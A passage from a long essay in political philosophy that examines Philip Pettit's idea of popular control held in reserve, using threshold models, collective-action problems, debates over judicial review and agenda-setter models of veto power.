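Real officials have consciences and don't know the value of *r*. Some fear bad press more than any tribunal. Still, the model helps answer a complaint Hindriks makes about Pettit's original theory. He says posts and autopilots illustrate how things get back on course, so it's unclear how the theory could explain why people sometimes break with a pattern for good. In the model, a pattern holds until the reserve falls below the threshold, then breaks.

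### Power that wastes away

Suppose again that an agent has a threshold of 0.25, and that the controller's chances of noticing and succeeding are each 0.9. Her willingness can fall from 0.8 to 0.31 without changing the agent's behaviour, because *r* is still just above 0.25. When her willingness reaches 0.30, *r* is 0.243 and the agent stops complying. She has lost more than half of her reserve without any sign of it, and by then she can correct only about a quarter of what follows.

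Each part of the reserve can shrink for ordinary reasons. People notice less when good results make checking seem pointless. They are less likely to succeed in stepping in if they have forgotten how to use a procedure, or if the agent has become too hard to replace. After ten years, the editor may have nobody else who could fill the page by six o'clock, and the columnist may know it. AI that drafts or screens decisions could change both what people notice and what they can still undo.

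Willingness is the hardest to judge, even for the controller herself. Pettit's theory of self-interest gives a reason for concern that he doesn't draw out in his 2000 article. The self-interest that makes officials fear correction can also make citizens reluctant to attempt it. Suppose that citizens are in the habit of standing up to officials, and think of themselves as people who would. On his account, such habits govern behaviour until they threaten a person's interests, and then alarm bells ring. A challenge that might get someone fired is the sort of thing that would set them off. Pettit also uses the theory to explain why people so often fail to resist oppressive states. They may have many reasons for staying quiet, but even without those reasons, each would be tempted to leave the risk to others.

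Good behaviour can also outlast the power that produced it. Hindriks describes an argument by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri that people typically obey a new norm because of the sanctions behind it, then gradually come to think the norm legitimate, until the sanctions hardly matter. In a civil service, for example, the first generation of officials might give reasons for their decisions because the courts would otherwise quash them, and the third because they think any decent official would. This is progress in most ways. But if the courts have meanwhile become too slow or too expensive for anyone to use, the public now depends on the officials' good character, as it would under a kindly master, even if everybody is pleased with the change.

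### Satisfied or powerless?

When a controller does nothing, counting her interventions is a poor way to tell whether she is content or helpless. Here is what an observer would see over 100 decisions if the agent in the model, whose threshold is 0.25, faced each of three controllers.

| Reserve strength | What the agent does | Corrections per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.648 | Complies every time | 0 |
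| 0.135 | Deviates every time | About 14 |
| 0 | Deviates every time | 0 |

The controller that intervenes most is a weak one. The strongest never has to intervene, so its record looks the same as that of a controller with no power. A fall in appeals might therefore mean that decisions have improved or that people have given up. An observer can learn more if somebody independent checks a sample of the decisions against the standard. Bad decisions that nobody corrects are a sign of weak control. Good decisions are harder to interpret, since either a strong controller or a well-meaning agent would produce them.

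People asked whether they are satisfied may not answer truthfully. Hindriks uses an anonymous referee's example of "Oppressia", a totalitarian society whose members must express their allegiance whenever an official is present. They all comply but secretly condemn the rule. Anyone counting these expressions would conclude that the state was popular, and a survey might be just as misleading if people suspected that officials would read it.

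Pettit says that we might learn from experience that the ball's path is resilient, without knowing why, or we might work it out from seeing the posts. So an investigator can watch what happens when something pushes the ball, or can inspect the posts.

Some pushes are unplanned. Pettit's example is American slave-holding, which he thinks economic interests made resilient even though slave-holders spoke of duty and religion. Before the Civil War, opponents of slavery never caused more than a temporary crisis. Without that opposition, an observer would have known much less about how resilient the institution was. Governments face pushes when a budget crisis or an ambitious new minister gives them a strong motive to cut corners. An investigator can also arrange a push. The newspaper's publisher could slip an invented libel into the copy and see whether the editor catches it, though he would have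 to continue the test to learn whether she would confront the columnist and win.

Testing an editor's reserve power means asking how it would work if she used it. Does the copy reach her before the deadline? Can she stop publication, and who could overrule her? When she last cut something, did it stay cut? A columnist's abandoned drafts would also be good evidence, since a note reading "she'd never print this" shows that the columnist dropped a piece expecting her to reject it, which the published columns would not reveal.

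In the 2025 handout, Pettit describes "standby" contestation as citizens being poised to protest at perceived abuses. In his 2024 Sydney talk, he likewise says they can control government on an active or a standby basis, in person or at arm's length. Researchers could check whether citizens are poised. Poised citizens should know roughly what the government has decided and where to take a complaint, and be able to name someone who complained there with some success. Citizens are not poised if those who believe they have been wronged mostly say they kept silent because complaining is useless.

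An investigator can prove that virtual control is weak more easily than that it is strong. If a well-founded challenge fails on a matter the government cares about, that is strong evidence of weakness, especially if similar challenges also fail. A successful challenge is weaker evidence of strength, because a government that wants to seem answerable will readily concede minor matters such as a parking fine. Successes are more informative when the government badly wanted to win.

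## Can a people that never acts together hold power in reserve?

Citizens who dislike a law are in a weaker position than an editor who dislikes a column. The editor can decide on her own to cut it, but each citizen has to guess what the others think, and few of them can do much alone.

Suppose a government plans to sell the country's water supply, and a million citizens oppose the sale. The government would give in if 100,000 of them marched in the capital. Each of the million would march if she expected a crowd that large, but otherwise she will stay at home, because a small march would achieve nothing and might cost her a day's pay. If nobody marches, do these people hold power over the sale in reserve?

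In one sense they could obviously stop it, since enough of them want to. But as long as each expects the others to stay at home, they all will, and their expectations will be correct. Pettit needs groups like this to have real power, because otherwise the people's virtual control is only a hope. Simpson, who told the story of the drinker and her key, thinks Pettit can't grant them that power without ruining his own theory.

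### Too much power or none

His argument goes like this:

1. People are free only if something outside the will of the powerful restrains those who could interfere with them. Goodwill doesn't count.
2. The state can interfere with everybody, so something outside the state has to restrain it.
3. In the end, only the people can do that.
4. The people is not an organised body with a will of its own. It has power because enough of its members could act together.
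5. So a group has power whenever its members could act together.
6. Everyone lives among groups whose members could overpower her by acting together, whatever the law says.
7. Only the self-restraint of those groups keeps her safe. Self-restraint is a kind of goodwill, so she isn't free.

If Pettit denies that a group has power just because its members could act together, then the people seems to have no power over the state, and the state dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible either way.

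He defends the idea of collective power with an example. A swimmer is in trouble and nobody on the beach can reach him alone, but the holiday-makers could form a chain. If somebody asks, before anyone moves, whether they can save him, the natural answer is yes. So a group can apparently have a power that none of its members has, even before it acts.

The same reasoning applies to dangerous groups. Simpson thinks that three kind masters still dominate their slave when any two of them could overpower him, because he would still be wise to flatter them and only their own wills restrain them. Simpson compares the slave to a Dalit, a member of one of the castes once called untouchable, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. Within living memory, mobs lynched Dalits for this. Suppose that the villagers all come to reject caste, and the Dalit now draws water without a thought of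 danger. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, so by Pettit's rule about goodwill he is no freer than before.

Simpson considers two tests for whether somebody has a power. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, suggested the first, which he thought republicans should accept, though he didn't endorse it himself. By this test, a person has the power to bring about a result if it would follow from her willing it while everybody else's will stayed the same. If a single citizen wills an end to the water sale, nothing happens, so by this test nobody has any power over it. Simpson therefore adds a test for groups, in which all the members will the result and coordinate. By that test the million can stop the sale, but they can also drag any one of their neighbours out of her house.

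His group test applies only to people who could coordinate, but he thinks coordination is easy. He suggests that readers in rich, stable countries underestimate how easy it is because they seldom see crowds form on the spot. His critics attack this part of the argument.

### What a crowd has to know

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept most of the steps in Simpson's argument, including the claim that self-restraint wouldn't make anyone free. But they deny that a group has power just because its members could act together. Their example is a woman who jogs through the same park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could successfully attack her together, though none could do it alone. Suppose two neighbours, picked at random, would both like to attack her and would welcome help. Lovett and Pettit say they still can't do it unless each knows what the other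 wants, each knows that the other knows, and both can see an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet. Neither can safely find out what the other wants, since asking a stranger to join in a mugging is risky.

They call a group that meets these conditions a capable team. Such a team can dominate people without doing anything. Suppose a black man walks into a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells him to leave, the rest will back the demand by force. Even if nobody says a word, he can drink his coffee there only because they allow it.

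In his paper for a September 2026 colloquium, Pettit makes the related claim that an individual who doesn't know she has the means to interfere with another person has, strictly speaking, no power to interfere. This is more plausible for the million, who may have no idea how many they are, than for a single person, who usually knows her own strength.

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, put the reply in terms of game theory. In their model, two people can stop a third from doing something, but only if both join in. Joining costs each of them a little, and success is worth more than it costs. With invented numbers, say a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, each faces these choices:

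| | The other joins in | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **You join in** | You gain 4 | You lose 1 |
| **You stay out** | You gain 0 | You gain 0 |

Both people join if each expects the other to, and neither joins if each expects the other to stay out. In the second case, neither has a reason to change, even if the benefit rises from 5 to 5,000, because a person who joins alone still loses 1. Ingham and Lovett conclude that a group is able to stop someone only if she would give way if its members acted, and they would act if they all wanted to stop her and cared enough. Otherwise the group is a "mere multitude", which neither dominates nor controls anyone.

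In this model, each player already knows what the other wants. So the million could learn from a poll that they all oppose the sale, know that protesters always meet in the main square, and still stay at home. Lovett and Pettit's conditions, as they apply them to the jogger, are therefore a little too weak. For constitutional abuses they ask for more, namely that any protester can expect many others to back her.

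Ingham and Lovett also revise the story of the well. Suppose every villager rejects caste and believes that everyone else does too. If each of them privately changed his mind, none would attack the Dalit, because each would expect to be alone. Simpson could object that they have rigged the result by changing what the villagers want but not what they believe about one another. But there is good reason to do so, because a master who turns cruel knows it at once and needs nobody's help, while the members of a crowd may all turn cruel and not learn for years that the others have too.

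The reply gives an awkward result, though, for three masters who live in the same house and could agree on an attack over breakfast. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave has good reason to fear these masters, but say that the masters don't yet dominate him, because he fears only that they will *become* able to interfere. It would be more natural to say that power comes in degrees, and that a group one conversation away from acting has more of it than a group that would need ten years.

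Small details can also decide whether a crowd forms, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter pointed out about riots in 1978. Suppose the million differ in how much company they need before they will march. One will march alone, another if one person is already marching, another if two are, and so on up to the last, who needs 999,999. The first marcher then brings out everybody. Now suppose the person who needed one companion decides she needs two. The first marcher walks alone, and the water is sold. No one has changed her opinion of the sale, and an observer who interviewed a thousand of these people would probably find no difference between the two countries.

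### Whom an organised people can threaten

Lovett and Pettit don't think every individual would have to fear the million if they were organised. A people that is ready to resist an unconstitutional government has norms and civic groups that support such resistance. Others would probably condemn anyone who tried to use those norms and groups against a neighbour.

This is true of some organisations in some countries. But organisation gives a group power without determining how the group will use it. Ingham and Lovett mention boycotts of shops that voluntarily desegregated during the civil rights era, and a team could organise these just as well as boycotts in a better cause. A newspaper that can bring a crowd to a square can also drive a family out of town.

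Law can make it harder for such groups to form, and social norms can discourage people from joining them. Simpson objected in 2017, before his rejoinder *Freedom and Trust* (2019), that norms need people to enforce them. Disapproval prevents only some thefts and even fewer murders, so each of us depends on others being willing to do more than disapprove. He concludes that freedom requires civic virtue and that Pettit must give up the rule that only outside restraints count.

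Ingham and Lovett rely on virtue too, since the citizens in their account prefer officials to obey the law and care enough to act on that preference. So Simpson is right that no arrangement frees us from relying on other people. But this doesn't show that everyone is equally dominated everywhere, since the customers in a segregated café could have thrown a man out that same afternoon, while those in most cafés today could not.

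Ingham and Lovett also ask how much restraint is enough. No law can deter someone who would gladly go to prison for the chance to lock up her flatmate, but that doesn't make everyone with a flatmate unfree. They say that we can ignore a possible motive if nobody would behave differently once it became common knowledge that the person lacked it. The flatmate's motive meets this test because people already act as if their flatmates had no wish to lock them up.

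A husband's legal power to stop his wife working can affect her even if she is sure that he would never use it. Employers who are less sure won't try to recruit her, so she has less reason to train for a job. They would all act differently if everyone knew that he would never use the power. Similarly, the people's control over a government has to deter every kind of minister that people have reason to plan for, but not one who would lose office and go to prison in order to sell the water.

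### One marcher in a million

Kolodny's own objection would apply even if the million were perfectly organised. According to Simpson, Kolodny argued that an equal but tiny share in a collective decision gives no individual control over it. If one marcher changed her mind about the sale, the march would go ahead without her. Simpson adds that a marcher can't be sure of an equal say, because some marchers are more charming or forceful than others, and she depends on the rest to listen to her.

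Pettit answers that each citizen can reasonably ask only for an equal share of control. Kolodny thinks this shows the worry was really about equality. In Kolodny (2025), *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, he calls concern about domination an "unstable amalgam" of two other concerns, the desire for protection from invasion and the desire not to rank below anyone else. On this view, a marcher whose influence is tiny has no complaint about that if everyone else's is just as tiny.

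Kolodny also allows that representatives can act democratically by doing what they expect voters to want at the next election. A government that drops the sale because it expects to lose the election over it might qualify, even though nobody has marched.

His view gives people less reason to care about unused power. As Pettit reads him, one person subordinates another only if the difference in power shows in how they treat or regard each other. So a minister who could sell the water over everyone's objections, but sincerely refuses to use or approve of that power, might subordinate nobody. He would still dominate people in Pettit's sense. Anyone who thinks the million have lost something when they can no longer stop such a minister has a reason to keep the idea of domination.

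### What the million object to

A controller also needs a standard for when to step in. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, argues that Pettit treats two different standards as one. Pettit's definition of popular control requires a direction that everyone willing to live as an equal accepts. His account of how democracy would achieve this control requires only that government break no norm that everyone accepts. A policy could meet the second standard without meeting the first. Ingham gives the example of a student who accepts the university's rules on marking but not the mark a professor gives him under those rules.

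He shows with a small example how strange the results can be. A government can choose plan X, Y or Z, and four norms permit different plans:

| Norm | Plans it permits |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | X, Y and Z |
| Fair equality of opportunity | X and Y |
| The difference principle (John Rawls's rule that inequalities must benefit the worst off) | X |
| Meritocracy | Y |

Two citizens, Dora and Eli, both accept efficiency and fair opportunity, and Eli also accepts meritocracy. The norms they share rule out Z, the government's first choice, so the government chooses X, which it prefers to Y. Eli finds X unacceptable because it conflicts with meritocracy.

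Then Eli drops meritocracy and fair opportunity and adopts the difference principle, so he now thinks that X is the only acceptable plan. But efficiency is now the only norm that he and Dora share, and it permits every plan. The government switches to Z, so Eli's conversion to X has led it to abandon X. Ingham proves that under popular control, as Pettit models it, either government sometimes responds perversely like this or a single citizen's norms fix its policy as a dictator's would.

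The same problem could leave the million without any protection. Suppose one person opposes the sale because she expects higher bills, another because the buyer is foreign, and a third because of the rivers. If the sale violates no norm that everybody accepts, the government can go ahead under the second standard, even though they all object. The first standard would forbid the sale, but in a divided country it might forbid almost everything else too.

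Ingham's book *Rule by Multiple Majorities* (2019) does not rely on a single popular will. According to his article with Lovett, citizens control officials in the sense that if enough of them wanted something strongly enough, they would take steps that made the officials do it. Different majorities can have this control at the same time without contradiction, because two majorities can never be united on opposite sides of a yes-or-no question. Any two majorities share at least one member, and she can't want the water both sold and kept.

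It is harder for a people to hold power in reserve over a question with more than two possible answers. In *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, Ingham (2013) imagines a country choosing whether to escalate a war, end it or carry on as before. Hawks would most like to escalate, then to end the war, then to carry on. Doves would most like to end it, then to carry on, then to escalate. Centrists would most like to carry on, then to escalate, then to end it. If any two groups make a majority, then most people prefer escalating to ending the war, ending it to carrying on, and carrying on to escalating. If all three majorities cared enough at once, the government would have to disappoint one of them, so they can't all have control over the whole question.

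Ingham's account is still better than Pettit's for the water sale. It depends on how many people care enough to act, even if their reasons differ. But it helps only large groups. A few hundred people harmed by the sale would still need a court or an ombudsman that could find in their favour.

### Organised and expected

The million people have power over the sale if they would march if they cared enough, because each expects enough of the others to come. Being able to march is not enough, so somebody has to give them the expectation that others will come.

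Opponents need to know how many they are, and to know that the others know it too. An unpublished government survey can't give them this knowledge, and neither can a private letter to each opponent. A front page works better because its readers know that other people have read it. Independent newspapers and broadcasters therefore inform individuals and also help them know what others have learned.

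People also need evidence that others will turn up. Unions provide it through strike ballots, which show each member how many others have voted to strike. The million could similarly sign a pledge to march on a certain Saturday if 100,000 others signed. Once enough people had signed, each would have that evidence, provided that she trusted the others to keep their word. People who have marched together before trust each other more easily. Lovett and Pettit think that the shared memory of successful protests helps a country resist abuses by giving people a blueprint.

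Someone must also set a date for people to protest. An opposition party can do this unless it supports the decision, and a charity that lives on government grants may not dare to. A country therefore needs several independent organisations that could call a protest, and laws that stop the government from punishing them for it. People with less access to these organisations can have much less power in reserve than others.

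Even a well-organised people has power over some decisions and not others. Lovett and Pettit point out that consumers who organise a boycott can affect where a producer sells his goods, but not the rest of his life. Similarly, people who would fill the streets over a cancelled election might do nothing about the water sale. A great advantage of contestation is that a single citizen can challenge the sale in court. But if the government ignored the court, she would need a crowd.

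Elections help here too, because they give everyone a date and a place and make the numbers public. Simpson remarks in a footnote that Pettit's account doesn't strictly need elections, and that analysing people's web searches and social media posts might one day replace voting. A government could perhaps learn from such data exactly what the million wanted. But unless it published the results, those people would not learn one another's wishes, and they would find it harder to resist if the government stopped listening.

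In the reserve-strength model, a people's willingness to act therefore depends largely on what its members expect one another to do. It can collapse even if nobody's opinion changes. If the union that used to call the marches closes, the million may lose their power over the water even though they all still oppose the sale.

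## Does the power to object make citizens equals?

If most citizens voted for the government that is selling the water, they can ask why one litigant and a few judges should be able to stop the sale. Several critics think that contestation, even if it works as Pettit hopes, leaves citizens less equal than voting does.

### Five hundred legislators and nine judges

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) imagines a citizen who disagrees with a law about rights. She asks why some five hundred legislators should decide a matter that affects a quarter of a billion people, and why the legislators who agreed with her didn't count for more. Waldron thinks a democracy has answers to both questions. The citizen had the same vote as everyone else in choosing the legislators, and majority voting gives each opinion the greatest weight it can have while all count equally.

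If the United States Supreme Court decides the matter, she can put the same questions to its nine justices, and Waldron thinks their answers are much worse. Elected politicians choose them, but voters can't remove them. They too settle disagreements by majority vote, five to four if necessary, although they don't represent anybody. He also argues that judges are no better than legislators at working out what rights people have, so nothing makes up for the loss of equality.

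Pettit's example of the woman who contests a planning decision showed that litigants are equal to one another. But Waldron complains mainly about the judges, who have more say than any litigant. He is also suspicious of litigants and thinks people tend to go to court when they want "greater weight for their opinions than electoral politics would give them".

Richard Bellamy, a British political theorist who is also a republican, makes a similar objection. He thinks that judicial review gives a few people more influence than their votes would, and that parties competing for votes that count equally protect people better against domination. *Non-domination and Political Institutions* compares his model, "political constitutionalism", with Pettit's rival republican account of democracy.

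Waldron's argument is limited in scope. He objects to courts that can refuse to apply a law passed by an elected legislature, but accepts that courts may make officials obey the law. His argument therefore allows the market trader who lost her licence to appeal. He cites research suggesting that most of the Supreme Court's constitutional cases concern low-level officials, not legislatures. He also assumes a country with a decent electoral system and legislature, where most people take rights seriously and disagree about them in good faith.

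### People who lose every vote

Suppose 20,000 of a province's 100,000 voters speak a minority language, and the parties have formed along language lines. The assembly closes the minority's schools to save money. Pettit's case for contestation is strongest for groups like this one, which are always outvoted.

Waldron would first ask what kind of minority they are. He distinguishes people who lose a vote from people whose rights the vote concerns, since these are often different groups. Many men support abortion rights, for example, and many women oppose them. Losing constantly also doesn't show that anyone has been wronged. Bolsheviks in the United States, he notes, lose because hardly anyone agrees with them. He worries when the people who keep losing also suffer for it, and when they share too few interests with others to build alliances. He accepts that his argument against judicial review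 fails for these "discrete and insular" minorities, a phrase from a Supreme Court footnote.

The language minority seems to be one of them, so Waldron and Pettit disagree less than they seem to about the case that matters most to Pettit. They still disagree about whether a country should keep such a court open to everybody in case a minority needs it. I think Pettit's position is stronger, since somebody has to judge whether a minority is being shut out, and the majority that closed the minority's schools is badly placed to do so.

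Changing the voting system might help instead. In *Guarding Against Imperium*, Dzoba borrows an example of a council whose five members each represent a district of 20,000 voters. Two rival groups have 36,000 voters each. One has 12,000 in each of three districts, so it wins three seats and controls the council. The other is spread across all five districts and wins none. Dzoba suggests larger districts that elect several members, with voters ranking the candidates. If all five members came from one district, a candidate would need just over a sixth of the votes to win a seat, and each group could win two.

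The same system would give the language minority one seat in five, so the minority would lose the vote on its schools by four to one.

Whether a court would do better depends on the judges. Waldron notes that the usual argument for courts assumes that elites sympathise with the minority more than ordinary people do, and that judges can act on this sympathy because they needn't fear the voters. If the judges share the majority's prejudices, going to court is pointless. Even winning in court may not be enough. The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, but Waldron points out that strong legislation, the Civil Rights Act, finally made the difference.

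In *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, Fallon (2008) argues that legislatures and courts should both be able to veto a law that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights. He doesn't claim that courts understand rights better than legislatures do. A second veto could still help, because each body could catch violations that the other missed. To use invented numbers, suppose that a legislature and a court would each miss 20 of every 100 laws that violate rights. If they make their mistakes independently, only four of the 100 will get past both. But if each would also wrongly block 10 of every 100 harmless laws, together they would block 19.

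A second veto protects the minority well if judges and legislators make different mistakes, but hardly at all if they share a prejudice. It also helps anyone who wants things to stay as they are. Waldron counts 170 labour laws that American courts struck down between 1880 and 1935.

### People who win every vote

In the same province, 60,000 voters are tenants, most of them poor. They come from both language groups, and on housing they vote together. They elect an assembly that gives tenants the right to reclaim rent when the heating fails. But if a landlord ignores the law, a tenant has to go to court to get her money.

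Suppose a case costs each side 5,000, neither side can recover its costs, and whoever sues has a 60% chance of winning. A tenant who is owed 1,000 would win 600 on average, and so lose 4,400 after costs. A landlord with 200 flats who wants the court to strike down the law has 200,000 at stake. He would win 120,000 on average, and so gain 115,000 after costs. Even if the judges are fair and the two cases are equally good, only the landlord's will reach them, so they will hear much more about the burdens on landlords than about cold flats.

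Axtmann thinks Pettit neglects this problem. He cites research showing that less affluent and less educated people take part in politics less, and that organised interests are even less likely to represent them. This is a difficulty for Pettit, who relies on campaign groups to bring challenges for people without time or money. The research covers political participation in general, so we can't use it to judge how large the gap is in courts and tribunals. But it would be surprising if the gap disappeared where people often need a lawyer. Axtmann also objects to calling such losses "tough luck" when they come from differences in power.

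The political theorist John McCormick, in *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), thinks wealth corrupts elections as well. As Dzoba summarises his account, money buys reputation and polish, and lets the rich fund candidates who will serve them. McCormick also complains, as Roussin reports in *La république au secours de la démocratie*, that Pettit's other checks mostly belong to small groups. The wealthy could therefore have the most influence over both the lawmakers and the editors of the laws.

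*What Kind of Democracy Should We Want?* (White 2014) describes McCormick's plan to revive the Roman tribunate in the United States. Each year a lottery would choose 51 citizens, leaving out the wealthiest tenth of the population and anyone with a significant record of political office. They would set their own agenda and call their own experts. Each year they could veto one law passed by Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision. They could also put at least one proposal to a referendum and start impeachments.

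This would give the tenants a power that doesn't depend on paying a lawyer. If a court struck down their law, the tribunes could veto the ruling. But they could veto only one ruling a year, and the tribunate wouldn't help a tenant with a broken heater. The tenants also wouldn't control the 51 tribunes, just as a town doesn't control the verdict of a jury chosen by lot.

Pettit can fairly reply that he never meant contestation to protect people only from majorities. He has also warned against leaving power to political elites, and IEET reports that he would deal with lobbies by limiting donations to candidates and perhaps giving them public money. Dzoba says Pettit admits the failings of elections and seems happy to consider additions like McCormick's. White wants protection from both majorities and elites, because a rich minority can be as tyrannical as a majority. That seems right, but it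 means opening a forum to everyone doesn't by itself give everyone equal access to it.

### Leaving it to the experts

Pettit would also take some decisions away from elected politicians. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) he argues that electoral interests can stop politicians from deliberating properly, and that some decisions should therefore be depoliticised to various degrees. His examples, which Axtmann collects, include criminal sentencing, the law on prostitution, and electoral boundaries.

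In *Unpolitical Democracy*, Urbinati makes three criticisms of this way of thinking: it uses deliberation as an antidote to democratic procedures, it has a negative idea of democracy, and it replaces political judgement with judgement modelled on justice. Sentencing shows why the third criticism matters. A judge asks whether a sentence is just for the defendant. Citizens who argue about sentencing also ask how much to spend on prisons and what prisons are for, and they may reasonably take sides. A body that hears only complaints of injustice may never reach those questions. Roussin is convinced by Urbinati's suspicion that this way of thinking comes from a deep doubt that citizens and politicians can think sensibly about the common good.

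In 2012 Pettit withdrew the word "depoliticisation", calling it unfortunate. According to Roussin, he now says that constitutional limits should make popular control easier and that the people can revise them. He also wants independent bodies to face enough challenges that nobody has reason to suspect them of serving a faction. IEET adds regular public reports, freedom of information requests and questioning by elected representatives. In its summary, however, it doubts that appointments would be as clean as Pettit imagines, since party politics sometimes dominates them in Ireland.

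These replies work better for some of his examples than for others. Politicians who draw their own electoral boundaries have a conflict of interest, but the worry about sentencing is that voters feel strongly about crime, which is not a conflict of interest.

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, is more concerned with the people who aren't on the commission. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she objects to arrangements that ask citizens to defer blindly to decisions they had no part in, whether experts or citizens chosen by lot make them. *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), which she wrote with Urbinati, argues against government by lottery, and its argument would apply to much of McCormick's plan.

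Lafont nevertheless defends the right to challenge laws in court. She thinks a legal challenge can reopen a public debate the majority thought it had finished, because the majority has to explain to the objector why the law respects her rights. On this view, the language minority can gain something from a case even if the judges don't have the final word. Waldron grants that after a Massachusetts court ruled for same-sex marriage in 2003, the couples who sued could feel that people were at last facing the issue directly. But he thinks courts generally distract people from such issues with arguments about texts and precedents. So the two disagree partly about whether a court case would in fact get the province talking about its schools or about case law.

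If the purpose of judicial review is to start a debate, courts may not need the power to strike laws down. In "weak-form" review, a court can declare that a law violates rights, but the legislature can keep the law. British courts can do this under the Human Rights Act 1998. The legal scholar Rosalind Dixon argues that even people persuaded by Waldron should treat weak review differently from strong review.

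Weak review can be too weak, however. White gives the example of a bill to cut welfare that disabled people had campaigned against. In January 2012 the House of Lords, Britain's unelected second chamber, voted for several significant amendments to it. The government then claimed "financial privilege", the Commons' right to the last word on money, and passed the bill without having to answer the campaigners' arguments, so the Lords' agreement with them made no difference. A legislature that may overrule an objection should at least have to give its reasons in public and then vote again.

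### What the tenants would need

A defender of editorial control has to make sure that people can use the forums as well as enter them. The obvious change for the tenants is to let them sue together. If 200 tenants with the same complaint share one case, it costs each of them 25, and each can expect a net gain of 575. Low fees, simple forms and reasonable deadlines would help those who must sue alone. The language minority would need interpreters, and judges who don't all come from the majority.

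Some people could not afford even a cheap case, or would not know that they had one. They need free advice and, for difficult cases, a publicly funded lawyer. The government that loses these cases must not be able to cut the money whenever it likes, or people would depend on its goodwill to challenge it. Public funding will also lead to more challenges, which will delay good laws as well as bad ones. It should therefore go first to people who couldn't otherwise object, rather than to someone like a landlord with 200 flats.

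Tenants also need someone to represent them. A tenants' union should be able to sue in its own name, so that no single tenant has to risk her landlord's anger. *Political Parties and Republican Democracy* argues that political parties are essential to contestation as well as to elections. Parties have reason to look for grievances that many voters share, including voters who would never join a campaign group. They have less reason to do this for the language minority, 20,000 people whose votes they don't need, so the minority would still depend on its own organisations.

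The province could check whether these measures were working by comparing the people who bring challenges with the people its decisions affect. If most tenants are poor but most of those who sue are not, the forum is still not equally open to poor tenants.

But even the best-funded tenants' union could not use a court to get a law the assembly had never considered. McCormick's tribunes could put such a law to a referendum, so even he did not expect a veto to be enough.

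## What a veto secures when someone else writes the proposals

McCormick's tribunes could propose laws as well as veto them, but some republicans have thought a veto was enough for the people. In the seventeenth century James Harrington wanted a small senate to propose laws and a larger popular assembly to accept or reject them, a design that Pettit counts among the forerunners of his own. Harrington explained the idea with the example of two girls sharing a cake. If one cuts it and the other chooses a piece, the first has every reason to cut it evenly.

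When one girl divides and another chooses, the chooser can take the bigger piece. An assembly that can only accept or reject a bill is worse off, because if it rejects the bill it gets whatever happens when no bill passes, which may be last year's law or no law at all. The value of a veto depends on this outcome, called the reversion point.

### Take it or leave it

In many American school districts, residents can approve or reject the budget their school board proposes, but they can't vote for a different one. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models votes like these. The proposer in the model wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps because it believes in schools. The paper also considers a proposer with a preferred amount, which is easier to follow.

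Suppose the possible policies lie on a line, with the people's ideal at 5 and the proposer's at 10. The people prefer whatever is closer to 5, and they accept an offer that is exactly as good as refusing. If they refuse, the policy will be 1, the reversion point. That is four steps from their ideal, so they will accept anything up to 9, which is also four steps away. The proposer knows this and offers 9.

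The people have voted freely, but the result is no better for them than refusing would have been. Other reversion points give other results:

| Reversion point | What the people would accept | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 9 |
| −2 | −2 to 12 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 | 7 |

Suppose policies lie on a numbered line. The proposer wants 10, and the veto holders want 5 and accept any proposal at least as close to 5 as the outcome of refusing. Without a veto, they would get 10 every time. With the same legal right to refuse, they get 6 if refusing would leave them at 4, 9 if it would leave them at 1, and still 10 if it would leave them at −2. If refusing would leave them at 7, they stay at 7, because the proposer never offers the 5 they would prefer.

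A power to amend brings the outcome back to 5, the policy the people prefer, because they can change any offer to 5 and pass it. Rival proposals have the same effect in Romer and Rosenthal's account. If anyone can propose an alternative, competition leads to the policy that the median voter wants, the median voter being the one with as many voters on one side as on the other.

Their example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge and must demolish the old one to do it. The best size for the new bridge shouldn't depend on the state of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more spending the department can get voters to approve. If it is bad enough, they will approve a bridge so expensive that every one of them would have preferred a cheaper one.

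Oregon used to set a limit, based on a school district's 1916 budget, on what the district could spend without a vote. In many districts the limit was zero or close to it, so rejecting the board's budget would have left almost no money for schools. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let districts spend at least as much as the year before, in cash terms, even if voters rejected the budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited the boards' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of a no vote.

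Rosenthal (2012) admits in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. It assumes that everybody votes, that there is only one vote, and that the proposer knows exactly what people will accept. In practice, a board can misjudge the voters and lose, and voters can also misjudge the board. In Lupia's (1992) model, voters know the existing policy better than the proposal and aren't sure what the proposer wants, though credible endorsements can help them. For example, a resident who hasn't read the budget may still learn something from whether the taxpayers' association supports it.

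### What it costs to say no

Contestation on Pettit's terms can do better than a bare veto, because a challenger can argue that a decision has no support in public reasons. Suppose public reasons permit only outcomes from 2 to 8. If the reversion point is 1, the people now get 8 instead of 9. That is a gain, but the proposer still chooses within the permitted range.

How far the proposer dominates the veto holders also depends on the reversion point, the outcome if they veto. If their ideal is 5 and the proposer shares it, they get 5 wherever the reversion point is. But if the proposer's views change, a reversion point of −2 means they may end up as much as seven steps from their ideal despite their veto, while a reversion point of 4 limits the loss to one step. People with a terrible reversion point and a friendly proposer are like a slave with a kindly master, because they are treated well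 only as long as the proposer stays friendly.

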